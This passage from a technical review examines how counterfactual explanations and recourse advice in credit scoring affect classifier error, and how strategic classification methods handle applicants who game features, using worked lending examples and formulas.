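| Gradient penalty (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez) | From 55 to about 96 per cent | Digits with a planted shortcut that fails in the test data |

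These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the datasets, the baselines and the size of the improvement in explanations all differ. Models trained with the recourse loss might also have lost less accuracy if their thresholds had been chosen for accuracy instead of F1. The table does not support a general rule about how much accuracy is lost by improving explanations. The drop in accuracy depends on how far the explanation term moves the classifier from the one that best fits the training data.

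The gradient penalty produced by far the largest gain in accuracy, in a test where the relation between features and classes had changed since training. On ordinary test data, removing the shortcut would have appeared to make the model less accurate.

### The claim about GMSC

Altmeyer and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the accuracy that counterfactual training lost on GMSC. The baseline's accuracy fell rapidly under attack, from which they infer that the baseline had relied on meaningless associations.

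A rapid fall in accuracy under attack shows that small alterations can cancel the patterns a model uses, but it is not good evidence that those patterns are meaningless. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, all 100 weak features carry real information, yet a model that uses them fails completely under attack.

Those patterns did help the baseline classify new borrowers from the same source, but they could still mislead a lender if they depended on circumstances that later changed, as with the bank branch in the earlier example. Testing this requires changed data, such as borrowers from a later year or another lender. Suppose the baseline is 78 per cent accurate on ordinary test data and the network with counterfactual training is 74 per cent accurate. Accuracies of 70 and 73 per cent on a later year's borrowers would support the claim, while 75 and 71 per cent would mean that counterfactual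 training had discarded useful information. The business loans on which Guo and colleagues tested RoCourseNet cover 16 different years and would suit this comparison.

The rise in measured sensitivity to age on GMSC also does not suggest that counterfactual training led the network to more meaningful features, though that measurement may be unreliable.

### How recourse can increase mistakes

Applicants change the data themselves when they follow a bank's advice. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compare a classifier's error before and after they do so. Without recourse, people have features $X_0$ and outcomes $Y$ from a distribution $P$. With recourse, some rejected people change their features to $X$, and the new distribution is $Q$. The two risks, or expected losses, are

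$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(f(X_0), Y)\big], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

The result depends on what the change does to the true outcome. Fokkema and colleagues study two extremes:

- In the compliant case, $Q(Y \mid X_0, X) = P(Y \mid X)$. Someone who pays her debt down to €14,000 becomes as likely to repay as people who already owed €14,000.
- In the defiant case, $Q(Y \mid X_0, X) = P(Y \mid X_0)$. Her record changes, but she is no more likely to repay than before.

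People can be defiant in this sense even when they follow the advice in good faith. Fokkema and colleagues use an example from König and colleagues, in which a classifier predicts from symptoms whether a patient has Covid. Taking cough drops may change the prediction, but it does not cure the infection.

The main theorem concerns a classifier that already makes the fewest possible mistakes. A person who pays no more than necessary for a counterfactual stops at the decision boundary, where both outcomes are equally likely. The classifier had been fairly sure about her, usually with good reason, and now its decision is no better than a coin toss. Writing $B = 1$ for someone who follows the advice, the increase in the error rate in the compliant case is

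$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(B=1, f(X_0)=-1\big) - P\big(B=1, f(X_0)=-1, Y=1\big)$$

The first part counts the mistakes the classifier makes about these people at the boundary. The second part subtracts the mistakes it made before, when it rejected people who would have repaid. If the classifier is optimal, fewer than half of the rejected people would have repaid, so the result is positive and mistakes increase. The increase is larger in the defiant case because most of the people who cross the boundary will default.

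### A worked example

Suppose a bank has 400 applicants, 100 in each of four debt ranges, and approves those who owe at most €14,000. Repayment would come from 90 of the applicants who owe less than €11,000, 60 of those who owe between €11,000 and €14,000, 40 of those who owe between €14,000 and €17,000, and 10 of those who owe more. The chance of repayment is 50 per cent at exactly €14,000, so this is the most accurate threshold. The bank makes 100 mistakes, approving 50 people who default and rejecting 50 who would have repaid.

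Now suppose everyone can pay off up to €3,000 to get a loan. The 100 people just above the threshold pay their debts down to €14,000. The last row of the table shows what happens if the bank expects this and lowers its limit to €11,000, where the chance of repayment is 75 per cent.

| | Mistakes if paying off debt makes people as reliable as others with that debt | Mistakes if it changes only the record |
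|---|---|---|
| No recourse, limit of €14,000 | 100 (25%) | 100 (25%) |
| Recourse, limit of €14,000 | 110 (27.5%) | 120 (30%) |
| Recourse, limit of €11,000 | 85 (21%) | 100 (25%) |

If the bank keeps the same limit, recourse increases its mistakes even when it makes people more likely to repay. Before the 100 people act, the bank rejects them all and is wrong about the 40 who would have repaid. After they act, 50 repay, but the bank approves all 100 and is wrong about the 50 who default.

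Whether this makes recourse harmful depends on how one values the mistakes. A correct rejection counts as much as a repaid loan in the error rate. If a repaid loan earns the bank as much as a default costs it, the 50 new repayers and 50 new defaulters leave its profit unchanged. Fifty more people get a loan and repay it, but 50 others take on a debt they cannot pay. Fokkema and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to cases where the institution and the applicants value outcomes differently. That extension is needed, at least for the compliant case, before one can accept their broader conclusion that recourse needs rethinking.

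The result also depends on where the advice leads people. Forty of the 100 people who acted would have repaid anyway, so the bank was wrong to reject them. It makes fewer mistakes afterwards if more than 60 per cent of the 100 repay after acting. In the compliant case, advice to bring their debts down to €11,000 would give a 75 per cent chance of repayment and reduce the mistakes to 25, but each person would have to pay off €3,000 more.

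This argument for plausible counterfactuals does not depend on how convincing they look. Fokkema and colleagues reply that methods for realistic counterfactuals consider how common an input is, but not how likely it is to have the desired outcome, so they avoid the extra mistakes only by luck. Counterfactual training partly answers this objection because it compares counterfactuals with real members of the target class. But Altmeyer and colleagues measured distances to those members, not the chance that an applicant matching the counterfactual would repay.

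### Tests with less accurate classifiers

Real classifiers are not optimal. Fokkema and colleagues show that, in the defiant case, recourse increases mistakes whenever most of the rejected people who act on it would have defaulted. In the compliant case, the majority must be somewhat larger if the chance of repayment at the boundary is not exactly one half. Recourse can make a bad classifier more accurate, because its accuracy was low to begin with.

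They tested ten classifiers on three artificial datasets, assuming the compliant case. On two of the datasets, the error rate rose for every classifier. For example, it rose from 0.07 to 0.25 for boosted trees on interlocking crescents. On the third dataset, a circle inside another circle, it fell from 0.52 to 0.36 for logistic regression, whose straight boundary cannot separate the circles.

Real data contain no outcomes for altered records, so Fokkema and colleagues trained a separate model on reserved data to estimate the probability of each outcome, then sampled new outcomes from those probabilities. On census data, the error rates of five neural networks rose from about 0.16 to between 0.25 and 0.38, depending on the network and the search method. The error rate of boosted trees with the Wachter search fell from 0.15 to 0.05. On GMSC, where only 7 per cent of borrowers are in the negative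 class, several classifiers did worse than one that approves everybody, and the estimates were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

These outcomes are only as reliable as the separate model, which has to make predictions for inputs unlike its training data. The experiments also used ordinary classifiers, not ones trained for recourse. Training for recourse would probably enlarge the effect, because the increase in mistakes is proportional to the share of people who act, and the recourse loss of Ross and colleagues more than doubled the share of rejected people in the Adult dataset who could act. But this training also moves the decision boundary, so the size of the effect would have to be tested directly.

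### When the bank anticipates recourse

A bank can protect itself by lowering its limit to €11,000, as in the last row of the worked example. It then lends to exactly the same people as it did without recourse, because anyone who owes between €11,000 and €14,000 pays off enough to qualify, and nobody who owes more can reach the limit.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the bank can choose a classifier that exactly offsets the effect of recourse. It can do so, for example, with a linear classifier and a fixed limit on how far people move. In the defiant case, the lowest error the bank can reach is the same with and without recourse, so applicants' effort benefits nobody. In the compliant case, the error falls because some borrowers have become more reliable.

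The improvement comes at the expense of people who needed no advice. Sixty of the 100 applicants in the second group would have repaid the loan anyway, and they now have to pay off an average of €1,500 in debt, assuming their debts are evenly spread. Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) call such costs a social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They prove that when institutions make their classifiers more robust to strategic behaviour, any gain for the institution raises the burden, and that the harm can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

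### Building people's response into training

Instead of adjusting the threshold afterwards, a developer can train the classifier on the records it expects people to submit. This is the approach of strategic classification, which assumes that people know the classifier and change their features when it pays. In the framework of Levanon and Rosenfeld, a person with features $x$ chooses

$$\Delta_h(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; h(x') - c(x, x')$$

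where $h$ is 1 for approval and −1 for rejection, and $c$ is the cost of the change. Approval is therefore worth 2, and nobody pays more than that to get it. Training minimises the loss on the changed records while keeping the original labels:

$$\min_f \sum_i \ell\big(f(\Delta_f(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda R(f)$$

The choice of $x'$ can jump when the weights change slightly, so the optimiser has no useful gradient. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the sudden switch from rejection to approval with a smooth curve and solve a series of simpler problems that approximate each person's choice. The optimiser can then compute how the weights affect that choice. The score has to be linear in the features people can change, but it can depend on the others through a neural network.

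On data about spammers in a social network, an ordinary classifier was 81 per cent accurate when nobody reacted to it, but only about 54 per cent accurate, close to chance, when the researchers simulated strategic behaviour. Training on the expected responses restored accuracy to about 80 per cent. This test favours the training method because the simulated users followed the same kind of rule that the training assumed. In a separate artificial example where the developer assumed the wrong costs, accuracy was 74 per cent, and training for the worst case in a range of possible costs raised it to 91 per cent.

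Keeping a model accurate when applicants respond strategically can burden those applicants. Levanon and Rosenfeld give an example of two applicants with almost identical features, at $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where only the second deserves approval. The cost of changing a feature equals the distance moved. If the approval threshold is 0, both applicants get approved. If it is 2, only the deserving applicant finds the move worthwhile, so every decision is correct, but her cost is nearly as large as the value of approval to her.

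The extra term $R(f)$ can counteract this. One version rewards the applicants' total gain after costs. A version for social burden adds up what deserving people have to spend:

$$R_{\text{burden}} = \sum_{i:\, y_i = 1} \; \min_{x':\, f(x') \geq 0} c(x_i, x')$$

A version for recourse penalises rejection that persists after the person has responded:

$$R_{\text{recourse}} = \sum_i \sigma\big(-f(x_i)\big)\,\sigma\big(-f(\Delta_f(x_i))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

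The penalty is 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64 for someone whose score rises from −2 to −1, and 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 for someone whose score rises from −2 to 1. On the credit-card data, all three versions gave the early improvements with little loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the theorem of Milli and colleagues, who proved that the institution's gains raise the burden, but not that relieving the burden must greatly reduce those gains.

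Levanon and Rosenfeld keep the original labels, so their method assumes the defiant case, where recourse doesn't change who deserves approval. Recourse then improves accuracy only when the people who use it already deserved approval. Ross and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, because their recourse loss labels every altered record as deserving approval. Paying off debt probably makes only some people more reliable, so both assumptions are too simple for lending.

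### Rewarding improvement over gaming

Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, let the assumption depend on the feature. They distinguish immutable features from two kinds that people can change: improvable features, such as education, where a change affects the true outcome, and manipulable features, such as social media presence, where a change affects only the prediction. They treat a feature as manipulable if its effect is unknown.

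Their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(h(x^{M}_*) \neq y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(h(x^{I}_*) \neq +1)\big]$$

where $x^M_*$ is the person's best response using only manipulable features, and $x^I_*$ her best response using only improvable ones. The first term penalises mistakes after gaming. The second penalises the classifier for rejecting people after they have done what they can to improve. (An earlier definition in the paper has the sign of the second term reversed.) If λ is very large, the best classifier approves everyone.

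In practice, an applicant can change both kinds of feature at once. Suppose her score is −2, income has a weight of 1, and changing social media presence by one unit takes half as much effort as changing income by one unit. If she changes income by $a$ and presence by $b$, the total effort is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/4}$. The table shows the changes that bring her score to zero with the least effort as the weight on presence falls, with her original score held at −2.

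| Weight on presence | Change in income | Change in presence | Total cost | Cost using presence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.79 | 4 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.00 | Impossible |

With equal weights, most of the rise in her score comes from gaming. When the weight on presence is 0.25, gaming alone costs more than approval is worth, and four-fifths of the rise comes from income. She also pays twice as much in total. Chen and colleagues prove that any non-zero weight on a manipulable feature invites some manipulation, so a bank can rule it out only by dropping such features and losing the information they contain.

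Chen and colleagues report that, on simulated and real data, their method was about as accurate as earlier strategic methods and led to more improvement and less manipulation, even when they had misclassified some features. That robustness matters because their method leaves the developer to decide which features are improvable, and this is a question of cause and effect. The second term also rewards approving someone after any honest change, however little it affects her ability to repay.

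A bank could instead build the requirement into its advice. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) uses a causal model to find the least demanding action that will bring about the desired real-world outcome with at least a chosen probability. In the worked example, setting this probability anywhere above 60 per cent would reduce the bank's mistakes about the people who act. The method does not retrain the classifier, but it needs a causal model, which few lenders have.

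### Whether advice stays valid when many people follow it

When lenders retrain their classifiers, the new data include people who followed the earlier advice. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants with a strong social media presence repay their loans, compared with 30 of 100 without one, and the bank approves any group in which at least 60 per cent repay. It advises the second group to build a strong presence. If they all do so but are no more likely to repay, 110 of the 200 people with a strong presence repay, or 55 per cent. After retraining, the bank rejects all 200, including the 100 it previously approved.

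Advice about debt would last longer if paying it off made people as likely to repay as others with the same debt. The chance of repayment at each level of debt would then stay the same, and so would the most accurate rule. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) find more generally that recommendations may stop working after retraining if they change, or depend on, features that do not cause the outcome. They advise recommending actions only on causes. RoCourseNet also accounts for retraining, but it does not model the shift that its own advice produces.

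A bank can use its own records to check which case applies. It would compare applicants who reached a debt of €14,000 by following its advice with otherwise similar applicants who already owed that amount. If the first group defaults more often, the advice has changed people's records more than their ability to repay.
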